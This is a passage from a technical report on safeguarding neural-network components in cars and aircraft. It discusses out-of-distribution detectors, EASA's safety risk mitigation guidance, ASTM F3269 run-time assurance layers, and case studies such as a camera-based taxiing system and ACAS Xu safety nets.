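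Yuhas and Easwaran, in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, point out that the monitor and the AI component both make heavy demands on the car's embedded hardware, and that each trades performance against resources. A monitor that needs a second large vision model adds to that demand. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) criticises earlier driving research for testing a narrow range of detectors, often only those that rebuild their input, as SMIRK's does. RISE's successor project, SMILE IV, is adapting the safety architecture to two kinds of small autonomous vehicle.

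### Measuring the hazard or judging the input

The battery monitor measures quantities that are part of the physical hazard. SMIRK's autoencoder checks whether an input resembles the AI component's training data, which is only indirectly related to the hazard. This difference determines where most of the engineering work is needed.

| | Battery monitor | SMIRK's autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Where the limit comes from | The chemistry of the cells | The images that developers collected |
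| Main design questions | Which sensors, where, and how independent | Which part of the image, which threshold, which distances |
| What tests must show | That it acts at the limit, and soon enough | That it rejects other objects but accepts people of every kind in the domain |
| After a change to the AI component | Tests of the monitor remain valid, though it may have to act more often | Tests of detector and safeguard together need repeating |

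For the battery, most of the work is in the architecture. Engineers can look up a safe voltage, but they have to measure the actual voltage in the right place. A hundred cells in series at 410 volts average a harmless 4.1 volts each, but one could still be at 4.4, so the monitor needs the voltage of individual cells. It also needs sensors that do not fail together with the network's sensors, and temperature sensors close enough to a hot cell to react in time. Blocking the estimate helps only if the charger stops when it receives no estimate. Skoglund and colleagues leave these decisions open, but once engineers have made them, the tests are fairly simple. Engineers can raise the voltage in small steps, with and without sensor faults, and check when the monitor acts.

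SMIRK's safeguard is easy to fit into an architecture because it takes an image and returns yes or no. But its threshold can't be derived from physics, so nearly all the evidence for it has to come from verification and validation, and that evidence is limited by the choice of test images. Without the construction worker in the verification data, the safeguard would have appeared to have almost no side effects.

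A team that retrains SMIRK's pedestrian detector cannot assume that old test results for the detector and its autoencoder still hold. *Performance analysis of out-of-distribution detection on trained neural networks*, an earlier study by Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, found that changes to a network that hardly affect its predictions can greatly affect how well a detector of unfamiliar inputs works. SMIRK's autoencoder is separate from the pedestrian detector, which should help, but it examines whatever area the pedestrian detector marks. The IET's hope that a separate safeguard might reduce retesting is much more plausible for the battery estimator.

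A safeguard cannot always rely on a physical measurement. Voltage and temperature reveal an overcharged battery, but no conventional sensor on a car can determine whether the object ahead is a person. SMIRK's radar already detects whether a collision is imminent, but identifying the object as a person requires some form of recognition.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can be useful even if it can't block outputs in operation. Hodge and colleagues describe uses for such detectors throughout development, including finding gaps in the training data. SMIRK's developers could have run the autoencoder on every kind of pedestrian in their operational design domain before freezing the design. If it kept rejecting a construction worker, they would have had reason to collect more images and retrain both networks, holding back new pedestrian figures for the final verification.

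## European aviation rules: safety risk mitigation as a block of its own

In both the battery and the braking studies, the developers decided for themselves that their AI component needed a safeguard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and their equipment, wants applicants for approval to decide explicitly whether theirs needs one. One of the four "building blocks" in its guidance on trustworthy AI, AI safety risk mitigation, is reserved for measures that make up for what applicants cannot show about the AI itself. The IET, by contrast, has no separate pillar for safeguarding.

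EASA develops this guidance in non-binding concept papers, although its staff can refer to them in certification projects. Issue 01, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (2021), covers systems that assist people. Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), adds systems that can act by themselves while a person oversees and can override them.

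### The four blocks

In Issue 02, the work falls into these blocks:

1. Trustworthiness analysis: the applicant describes the system and its users, then assesses safety, information security and ethics.
2. AI assurance: the applicant shows that the developers built the AI properly. Most of this is learning assurance, which means evidence about the data, the training and the model's performance on inputs it has not seen.
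3. Human factors: the applicant designs the explanations that pilots or controllers receive, the division of tasks between people and AI, and the handling of errors and failures.
4. AI safety risk mitigation: the applicant deals with the risk that remains after the work on assurance and human factors.

Every applicant has to carry out the whole trustworthiness analysis. The depth of the other three blocks depends on how critical the system is and how much authority it has.

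Hazard assessment, safeguards and evidence about the AI therefore have separate headings, but EASA places some safeguards outside the fourth block. In Issue 01, it put input and output monitoring under explainability, because the purpose was to warn users when the system left its intended conditions or performed badly. In Issue 02, it asks for requirements on detecting unfamiliar inputs as part of AI assurance, and allocates them to the "AI/ML constituent", the learned model with the conventional software and hardware immediately around it. Under human factors, the system should diagnose its own failures and propose a solution, such as a backup.

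A detector like SMIRK's autoencoder would therefore come under AI assurance, while a conventional monitor that disables the AI would come under mitigation. This division is sensible because the detector is itself a learned model. But a team that looked only in the mitigation chapter would miss several safeguards.

### When an applicant needs mitigation

EASA anticipates that, for some applications, it may be impractical to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability. The unmet objectives leave a residual risk. For example, the developers of a system that finds runways in camera images may be unable to show how often it will fail at airports missing from its training data. The agency also wants precautions because aviation has little experience with AI in service.

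Objective SRM-01 contains the trigger. Once applicants have defined the activities under all the other blocks, they should decide whether they have covered explainability and learning assurance well enough or need "an additional dedicated layer of protection". They should consider:

- how far they have met the explainability objectives;
- how far they have met the learning assurance objectives;
- any relevant experience in service;
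- the AI level, since more authority for the AI makes mitigation more likely to be necessary;
- how critical the AI's function is.

EASA sets no threshold for any of these. It asks only that the mitigation be commensurate with the "residual risk/unknown", but how reliable a safeguard must be depends on how often the network fails, which the applicant may not know. Suppose an AI system steers an aircraft along taxiways, and the aircraft may leave the taxiway no more than once in 100,000 hours. If the network steers dangerously once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup may fail on at most one in 100 of those occasions. If it does so once in ten hours, they may fail on at most one in 10,000. Applicants who could not complete learning assurance are the least likely to know which figure applies. They can assume a very poor network, but then they need a much better safeguard.

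Applicants can make the decision under SRM-01 once they have defined the other activities, before completing them. This is earlier than in the IET's chapter on V and V. Applicants may still learn only after training that the model generalises worse than they hoped, so it would be prudent to leave room for a backup from the start.

Applicants may not use mitigation to make up for gaps in the trustworthiness analysis. This is a good rule because the limits a monitor enforces come from the hazards analysts found. If they don't consider that the taxiing aircraft might meet a tow truck, the monitor will have no way to detect one.

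EASA is less clear about whether mitigation covers human factors. The introduction to Issue 02 says mitigation may address gaps in both AI assurance and human factors, but the mitigation chapter says it is only for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, which were the names of the blocks in Issue 01. The narrower wording makes more sense, because a monitor on the AI's output can't detect that a pilot has misunderstood who is steering.

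### The means EASA accepts

Objective SRM-02 is to put the mitigation in place. EASA lists two means that applicants may use:

- monitor the AI's output, take the AI out of action when necessary ("passivation"), and recover through a conventional backup;
- let the user switch off the AI function, where relevant, so that wrong outputs don't distract them.

As a more distant possibility, the agency mentions "licensing" an AI agent, presumably much as an authority licenses a pilot.

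The off switch is the only form of human oversight on the list. EASA covers other forms, such as the ability to override a Level 2 system at any time, in the definition of that level and under human factors. The switch is also by far the weaker of the two means, because it works only if somebody notices the error. EASA warns in the human factors chapter that users may rely too heavily on the AI and accept its output uncritically. A pilot can ignore a poor suggestion for a radio frequency, but a system that steers the aircraft needs a monitor that works even if the pilot doesn't notice the error.

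EASA describes the aim as minimising the probability of the AI "producing unintended or unexplainable outputs". Neither means does that. A monitor blocks some of the network's outputs after they are produced, but leaves the network itself unchanged. It can detect an output that breaks a limit, but not one that nobody can explain. If the taxiing system swerves for no apparent reason but stays within its limits, the monitor will not intervene. Mitigation can therefore limit the harm from a network that developers could not fully verify, but it does much less to make up for missing explanations, because the pilot and the accident investigator will still not know why the network did what it did.

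### The safety assessment still sets the level

Aircraft developers already assess what would happen if each function failed. They classify the failure condition by its effects and assign a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to D. (A fifth level, E, is for functions whose failure has no effect on safety.) EASA keeps this procedure for AI and adds guidance on what is specific to learned components. It also limits how critical those components may be. It initially accepts the following for aircraft, where supervised learning means learning from labelled examples:

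| Worst failure condition | Level | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | No | No |
| Hazardous | B | No | No |
| Major | C | Yes | No |
| Minor | D | Yes | Yes |

EASA says the limits exist because there are no methods yet for meeting some of the most demanding objectives. It intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

A safeguard doesn't exempt an applicant from this table. EASA adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". Aircraft designers can normally develop one element to a lower level if an independent element protects against the same failure, much as car makers can split an ASIL. EASA doesn't allow this for the AI items themselves. It is less clear whether a backup outside the constituent could lower the level of the whole constituent, and therefore of the items inside it,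 but this would defeat the purpose of the rule.

An applicant can therefore use mitigation to compensate for some gaps in the evidence, but not to lower the standard by which EASA judges it. For a level C function, the applicant still works through the level C objectives for the AI and adds a safeguard for those it can't fully meet. This is stricter than the automotive scheme and gives developers less reason to pair a poor model with a simple monitor and do nothing more.

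EASA then expects applicants to evaluate the safeguard in the safety assessment and, "if necessary", to define and verify safety requirements for it, which may include independence from the AI. For the taxiing system, the analysts would have to consider what happens if the monitor stops the aircraft by mistake while it is crossing an active runway, and find out whether the monitor and the network use the same position signal. The words "if necessary" and "may" are surprisingly weak, because it's hard to think of a monitor that an applicant could rely on without requirements or some independence.

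### A lookup table beside a neural network

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) describes a different way of containing a network's errors. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, work on systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The designers of ACAS X, a new generation of these systems, calculate the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in tables. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres takes more than 2 gigabytes, but the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

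A neural network can learn the table and take up far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers therefore proceed as follows:

1. They train a network on the full table.
2. They run it on every entry and find the errors.
3. They store the correct advice for those entries in a second, smaller table, which they call a safety net.
4. In operation, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

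In the best configurations, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the data correctly. The network and small table together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original for horizontal advice, and more than ten times less for vertical advice. These figures are for simplified open-source versions of the tables, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

Christensen and colleagues say the combination is correct for every tabulated situation and exceeds EASA's requirements for protection against wrong outputs. Real aircraft are usually between the tabulated points, so safety also depends on how the system matches an encounter to the table. An earlier version of the method used formal proofs to cover whole regions between the points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

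EASA also uses "safety net" as its example of a conventional backup, but the lookup table is quite different. It corrects errors that developers found before the aircraft took off, so it is closer to assurance than to mitigation. It can't respond to anything unforeseen, such as a sensor that reports the other aircraft in the wrong place. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, and nobody has one for camera images of runways.

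The example shows how strict the limits on criticality are. Christensen and colleagues say that wrong advice could be catastrophic. If the safety assessment put the function at level A or B, the agency would not initially accept the network, even though someone had checked its answer to every tabulated situation. That seems harsh for this network, but an exception would require a precise test of when checking is exhaustive enough.

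### A layer or a heading?

EASA's safety risk mitigation block consists of two objectives, and meeting them does not always add the layer of protection that EASA describes. Under SRM-01, an applicant with strong evidence can conclude that no mitigation is necessary, and an off switch hardly counts as a layer. Only an applicant who chooses a monitor with a backup adds a separate part to the architecture, and the requirements for that part come from the safety assessment.

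The mitigation chapter is also too short to guide the design of such a layer. It does not cover how quickly a monitor must act, how to switch safely to the backup, or how to measure coverage. Designers need other sources, such as ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in aircraft. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the machine learning process standard from SAE and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, was still a draft in October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

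The heading is still useful because it makes a missing safeguard visible. A manager following the IET guidance could finish every chapter without recording why the system has no safeguard, whereas a certification engineer using EASA's scheme can ask for the answer to SRM-01. Applicants might treat the block as permission to do less work on the AI, but EASA's refusal to lower assurance levels is a reasonable defence against that.

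### From concept paper to proposed rules

EASA's first AI roadmap, which preceded the concept papers, already included mitigation as one of its four blocks. Mitigation's place as a separate block has been less stable since the agency began turning its guidance into rules.

| Document | Date | Place of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 01 | December 2021 | Own block, with two objectives |
| Issue 02 | March 2024 | Own block, with nearly identical objectives |
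| Rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Probably within risk assessment |
| Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Own block, with more emphasis on advanced automation |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Unpublished in September 2026 |

Between Issues 01 and 02, EASA changed the safety risk mitigation block less than the surrounding blocks. It widened "learning assurance" to "AI assurance" and "explainability" to "human factors".

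NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, the form in which EASA puts draft rules out for comment. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, set Issue 02 as the starting point, so the notice presumably has the same four blocks.

Most of the available accounts suggest that EASA's AI framework does not treat safety risk mitigation as a block of its own. The agency's announcement, reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, names AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone website 120magl, lists mitigation under the article on risk assessment, with hazard classes and assurance levels. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation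 authorities, EASA (2026) groups its framework into assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics, and puts override and recovery under human oversight. However, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal, EASA still counts safety risk mitigation among the framework's key elements.

Mitigation thus seems to remain a duty, but probably without its own block. This would matter if SRM-01 disappeared as well. In a risk assessment, analysts propose a mitigation because they have found a hazard. Under SRM-01, applicants must also consider a safeguard when they cannot show something about the AI, even if they can't name the hazard that might result. This requirement is the most distinctive part of EASA's approach, and a rule that omitted it would lose much of the benefit of the separate block.

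In comments that Halldale collected, the regulatory team at CAE, a training company, describes mitigation as one step in a continuous cycle of finding, assessing and monitoring hazards, which fits where the proposal appears to place it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, challenges the premise of a mitigation block. It considers systems unsuitable for safety-related uses in aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA, by contrast, developed mitigation because it expected some opacity to remain.

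The pilots' association has a strong point in demanding explanations, since a monitor doesn't provide any. But applied strictly, that demand could rule out even a collision-avoidance network for which developers had checked every tabulated answer. The association also warns that AI may produce a made-up answer outside its design domain without alerting the user. The user would then have no reason to turn it off, which is a good argument for an automatic monitor over an off switch.

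Public comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. It had also not yet published the second AI proposal, which will apply the general framework to areas such as airworthiness and air traffic management. The first two proposals of 2026 are on other subjects. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists the first under aerodromes, and EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026) concerns environmental protection. Until the second AI proposal appears, the link between the new specifications and the existing aircraft safety assessment is incomplete.

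### Mitigation when nobody is watching

EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also adds Level 3 (advanced automation), where the person responsible may be far away or absent.

According to mefby's blog post on the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mitigation is still a separate block, but its purpose is now to manage the dangers of automation with little or no direct human oversight. This is partly a change of emphasis, since SRM-01 already made mitigation more likely at higher AI levels. But the lack of human oversight is a different problem from missing evidence, because even a perfectly verified system may need something to replace the pilot who would have noticed a fire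 on the runway.

mefby describes two new kinds of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, so that person can't correct an error the system fails to detect. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" takes the person's place. This comes closer to a separate layer than anything in the earlier issues. However, people notice problems that nobody wrote down. A system built to imitate them must either confine itself to dangers that engineers can specify or use AI of its own, which would need assurance too.

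The proposal would also relax the ban on lower assurance levels. A board at EASA could lower the required level by one step if the applicant shows that the AI system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A monitor and a backup would not be enough by themselves to justify the reduction.

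## Run-time assurance in aircraft: a standard for the separate layer

EASA accepts a monitor with a backup as mitigation but does not explain how to build either. F3269, from the standards body ASTM, is almost entirely about how to build them. It defines the safeguard as a separate layer with its own parts, requirements and assurance levels, and it places almost no requirements on the AI component inside. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

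ASTM offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show before flight that each part works. For avionics software, they trace the code to requirements and measure how much of it their tests exercise. Developers learn little about a neural network from either method. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that all of a network's neurons are active to some degree on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

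### From Simplex to F3269

The idea behind the standard predates the current interest in neural networks. In 1998, researchers associated with Carnegie Mellon University described the Simplex architecture, which was meant to let engineers upgrade control software safely while a system was running. The new controller runs the system, and a simpler, trusted one takes over if the new one malfunctions. Lui Sha, one of the researchers, later used the phrase "using simplicity to control complexity" to describe this approach.

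Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe in *ASTM F3269* how the idea developed from there into the standard, which they helped draft. The US Air Force's research laboratory called the idea "run-time assurance" in 2013, and later work added several recovery actions to choose from. ASTM published the first edition of the standard in 2017.

ASTM wrote the standard for drones but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. It calls the untrusted part the "complex function", which can be anything not developed to accepted aviation practice, such as a neural network or a component from the car industry. In ASTM's first worked example, the complex function is the pilot of a US Air Force F-16. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system leaves the pilot in control until impact is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the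 terrain. The system doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious or disoriented to do this.

### The parts of the layer

For example, if a neural network controls an aircraft while it taxies, the network is the complex function. In normal operation, its commands go straight to the steering and brakes. Four other parts surround the network.

The input manager checks data before the rest of the layer uses it. It first removes, limits or marks impossible values, such as a heading of 400 degrees. It then compares independent measurements with a known model of how they should relate. If the satellite receiver reports that the aircraft is standing still while the wheels turn at 10 metres per second, one of them is wrong. The input manager also passes on each measurement's accuracy and age. Neither the battery monitor nor the car's steering limiter in the earlier examples had an input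 manager, and one bad sensor could make either one fail.

The safety monitor determines whether the network may stay in control. It can observe the network's commands, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both. Observing the aircraft is often easier, because the monitor can then check where the aircraft is heading without computing the right steering command. If designers use several monitors, they need an arbitrator to resolve conflicting outputs.

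Only the monitor controls the switch, which connects exactly one source of commands at any time. Designers have to ensure that switching sources doesn't cause a harmful jolt, and they should prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth between sources.

Finally, the recovery function supplies trusted commands that keep the aircraft within its limits. It might brake to a stop or steer by a simpler method, and ASTM also allows a person to perform this function. It may use only data that have passed through the input manager, and it must be ready when the monitor selects it. When the danger has passed, the monitor may return control to the network.

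### Who has to prove what

Assurance depends on the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function. Designers set the assurance level for these four parts by assessing what could happen if the complex function failed. If that function needs level A, the strictest, Nagarajan and colleagues say all four parts need level A too. The recovery function may perform less well than the network, but it has to work safely wherever the network operates.

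Designers then derive requirements from F3269, write them into the specification of the aircraft or subsystem, and verify and validate them there. Hazard analysis sets the level, and the architecture supplies the parts.

ASTM is much less strict about the complex function itself. It says designers "should not" use run-time assurance to make up for a poor design, but in ASTM's vocabulary that is a recommendation, not a requirement. One aim of the standard is to let developers change the complex function after certification with little new approval work, much as Simplex was meant to allow upgrades. EASA gives developers less freedom because it refuses to lower the assurance level of AI items.

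### Deriving the trigger threshold

In F3269, the "predefined bounds" are the limits of acceptable behaviour, and the layer has failed if the aircraft crosses them. The monitor must act earlier, at a trigger threshold inside the bounds, so that the recovery function can keep the aircraft from crossing them.

The following illustration shows how a team might get from a hazard to a threshold:

1. The hazard is that the taxiing aircraft rolls onto a runway in use.
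2. The bound is the painted line where it must wait.
3. The aircraft moves at 10 metres per second, and detecting the problem and switching to the brakes takes half a second. It covers 5 metres in that time.
4. The brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs another 25 metres to stop.
5. The monitor must therefore act at least 30 metres before the line, plus a margin for measurement error.

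For speed v, delay τ, braking deceleration b and margin m, the threshold distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2b) + m.

This is the same sum as in the barrier function for the warehouse truck. Almost every term comes from the hazard and the recovery function, so the team can calculate it without knowing how the network works. The exception is the first term, because the network is still in control during the delay. If the network accelerates the aircraft at 1 metre per second squared in that half second, the aircraft needs 32.7 metres instead of 30. The margin has to cover the worst command the network could give, as well as sensor errors.

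Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so an error in speed causes a proportionally larger error in distance. If the aircraft is actually moving at 11 metres per second, it needs almost 36 metres. On a slippery surface that halves the braking, it needs 55 metres. A fixed threshold would also stop a slow aircraft needlessly, as with the truck, so ASTM allows thresholds that change during operation. It also advises designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms, which discourages them from choosing an excessively large margin.

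The half second needs particularly careful checking. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to choose and start a recovery function. If the team left out a one-second start-up, the aircraft would pass the line by 10 metres.

A threshold is useful only where the monitor can detect the danger and the recovery function can deal with it. ASTM calls the set of such conditions "coverage", which is a different use of the word from the share of unsafe outputs a safeguard can detect. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each monitor is proven to work, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the same for the recovery functions, then

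coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …).

If an aircraft's only monitor relies on satellite signals that fail beside the terminal, the safeguard does not cover that area, however good the brakes are. Designers have to fill such gaps with another monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation there. Forbidding operation can be difficult because something or someone has to detect the forbidden conditions, such as ice when the brakes are proven only on dry surfaces.

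### An aircraft that taxies by camera

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built a layer of this kind around a Boeing taxiing system, with support from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cofer and colleagues based the layer on the 2017 edition of F3269, according to their paper, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*. In the taxiing system, a neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. The layer has to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily on a runway, where it would obstruct other traffic.

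Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three conventional ways of estimating how far the aircraft is from the centreline:

- The preferred monitor adds up velocity readings from GPS.
- A vision monitor finds the line by detecting edges and patterns, without machine learning. The layer uses it if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error.
- An inertial monitor adds up accelerations, for use when the other two are unavailable.

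The layer then predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The slow command is useful because, with the figures from the runway example, halving the speed cuts the distance needed from 30 metres to less than 9. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' certainty to increase, which can make a full stop unnecessary.

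A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. Its result helps determine when the aircraft may resume after temporarily slowing or halting. This use of such a detector is much safer than SMIRK's, where a mistaken alarm could prevent the car from braking for a person. Here, a mistaken alarm prolongs a delay, and a missed alarm returns control to the network while the other monitors are still working.

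For the tests, the researchers deliberately trained networks poorly. They trained one only on morning images and had it taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. In both cases the layer intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

These demonstrations show that the layer can catch a bad network, but they were not a statistical test and don't show how reliably it does so. The chosen fault also made the layer's task easier, since GPS and inertial sensors work equally well in any light. A worn or misleading line would have been a harder test, because it could cause errors in both the network and the vision monitor at the same time.

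The three estimates are also less independent than they look. The vision monitor resets the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the vision monitor locked on to the wrong line, its error could spread to the other two. The researchers used formal specifications to generate the logic that selects a monitor and issues commands, along with a proof that the logic is correct. But the proof does not show that the estimates going into the logic are correct.

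Cofer also questions more generally whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because conventional instruments measure position. The aircraft probably still needs the network because steering along a line takes more precision than detecting that the aircraft is leaving the runway, which a monitor accurate to a few metres can do. The case for the layer depends on the monitor not having to be as good as the network.

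NASA researchers have since worked on a similar system for drones. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) organises its analysis around EASA's objectives for learned components.

### Proofs that set the safeguard's boundary

The monitors in the taxiing system check during operation whether the network is performing well enough. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) made that check before flight. ACAS Xu is the drone version of the collision-avoidance system whose tables Christensen and colleagues later compressed. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. According to Pagetti (2023), who presented the design, neural networks reduce the memory needed from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes.

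Damour and colleagues wanted to know exactly where a network departs from the tables. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained networks on the full tables. Overfitting, which developers normally avoid, was welcome here because the aim was to reproduce the tables.
2. They divided the possible encounters into boxes, with table entries at the corners.
3. For each box, they tried to prove that the network could give only advice that the table gives for that box. If the corners say "weak left" and "strong left", either is acceptable anywhere inside.
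4. Where the proof failed, they kept the corresponding part of the original table.
5. In flight, a small check module finds the box that matches the encounter and uses the table for failed boxes and the network for all others.

They first ran a fast verification tool that either confirms a box is correct or returns "unknown". This took about 15 minutes. Slower tools then took two to three days to check the remaining boxes. The list of failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes for an earlier set of networks and about 4 kilobytes for each of the two new designs. At 24 bytes per box, that is around 170 failed boxes out of 304,000 for each design.

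The result is impressive but covers only part of the problem. The researchers fixed the two aircraft's speeds at about 133 and 126 metres per second and assumed they had already lost vertical separation. They argue that these speeds are the worst case "most of the time", which leaves some cases unproven. Allowing the speeds to vary would create almost 37 billion boxes. If the slower tools' running time grew in proportion, the work would take more than 600 years on the same equipment.

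In the ACAS Xu design, the results of verification and validation determined where the safeguard acts. The boundary is therefore specific to one network. A retrained network will fail in different boxes, so the team has to repeat the proofs and replace the stored tables. Designers derive the runway line from the hazard and the brakes, so retraining the network doesn't move it. The ACAS Xu design lacks the easy upgrades that F3269 is meant to allow, but the team knows before take-off where the network is wrong.

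Damour and colleagues say their design covers both learning assurance and safety risk mitigation in EASA's scheme. Their assurance case has 120 elements, many of which depend on the authorities accepting the tables as the correct answer.

### Which architectures suit a learned component

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examined the architectures that aircraft designers already use and what happens when one part is a neural network. They also looked at newer proposals, including some from the car industry.

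| Architecture | How it works | Difficulty with a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The component acts alone and carries every safety requirement | Nobody has an accepted way to show its failure rate |
| Active-monitor | A monitor blocks or flags wrong outputs | Simple range checks may miss outputs that are wrong in context |
| Backup | The component detects its own failure and hands over | There is little evidence that it can diagnose itself |
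| Run-time assurance | A monitor switches control to a trusted alternative | The monitor has to detect every kind of failure |
| Value overriding | A safe worst-case value replaces an uncertain estimate | A network can be confident and wrong |

They consider a single channel acceptable only where safety requirements are minimal. Simple monitoring is suitable only when losing the function is tolerable, as it is for an altitude suggestion but not for steering. In a conventional backup arrangement, the main channel can have level A and the backup level C. With a learned component, designers would have to give the backup the higher level instead.

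Run-time assurance combines monitoring with a backup, and Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that it works well in aviation. They are less confident about using it with AI. If the layer needs level A, current practice imposes three conditions:

- the AI component must still reach at least level C;
- the layer must correctly detect all of the component's failure conditions in all operating conditions;
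- no failure of the component may cause the monitor to fail.

They think designers can meet the last condition in principle by isolating the monitor, but doubt that anyone can meet the other two. Designers may also claim the reduction from A to C only once, so if they have already used it at the aircraft level, they can't use it again for a subsystem.

The condition on detection is the hardest to meet. F3269 allows operation only within the layer's coverage, which reduces "all operating conditions" to a smaller set. This works when the monitor has a reliable reference for comparison. The taxiing system had independent measurements of position, and ACAS Xu had a complete table. A network that recognises obstacles has neither, and Fenn and colleagues note that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. They propose checking operating conditions, for example with a separate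 light sensor for a network trained in good visibility, but this helps only with causes of failure that engineers already understand.

They also warn about giving the monitor the cleaned-up sensor data that a network's software usually produces. Reusing that data would be efficient, but the monitor would then depend on code that nobody had developed to the monitor's assurance level. Designers would have to raise that code to level A or let the monitor read the raw data, which is why F3269 includes the input manager in the trusted part.

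Fenn and colleagues are rightly sceptical of a version of value overriding that accepts more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. This version conflicts with the aviation principle of keeping margins for unforeseen conditions. It also requires the system to judge the risk correctly, and that judgement may depend on the same kind of perception the designers were trying to protect.

### ARP6983 and ED-324: a standard for the component inside

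The condition that an AI component reach level C exposes a gap in F3269. ASTM treats the component as unassured, but established practice still requires considerable evidence about it when it is part of a level A function. This evidence could come from following SAE and EUROCAE's draft standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which covers learned components up to level C.

The joint committee has existed since 2019 and has missed several target dates. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the publication target. The target is now the end of the year, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists supporting information and use cases for June 2027.

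The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers still have to assess hazards at the level of the aircraft's functions, and they can't use the standard if the component needs an assurance level above C. Most of the document covers how to develop the component and its data. SAE International and EUROCAE say it does not change existing system-level standards, and their presentation does not discuss run-time monitors or backups.

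Architectural mitigation therefore seems to remain a matter for those system-level standards, but it could still determine whether a team may use ARP6983. Designers assign a level to an item, meaning a single piece of software or hardware, only after dividing a function among several parts. For a level A function, they might put a level A monitor and recovery function around a network and assign level C to the network, which would bring it within ARP6983's scope. In Europe, however, EASA bans such level reductions.

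The draft has already influenced research. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, a follow-up to the ACAS Xu study, arranges its safety argument around the objectives the committee was developing. But even a network developed perfectly to level C needs a monitor that detects its remaining errors, and a process standard for the network won't solve the problem of detecting them.

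### Newer trials and approvals

The taxiing and ACAS Xu studies are five or six years old, and later projects have moved towards flight and certification. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA flight campaign with several safety functions built on run-time assurance. These functions monitor for loss of control, loss of navigation, a broken command link and obstacles that are too close. A separate mitigation function tracks which autopilot modes are available, chooses among possible responses, and triggers a manoeuvre itself or through the pilot. This is close to the arrangement of several monitors and recovery functions in the second edition of F3269.

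In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. By 2025 it had agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes complies with airworthiness rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the company deliberately chose a level D function, where the pilot always decides. The FAA and the company could therefore settle what counts as evidence for a network without also settling what counts as an adequate monitor.

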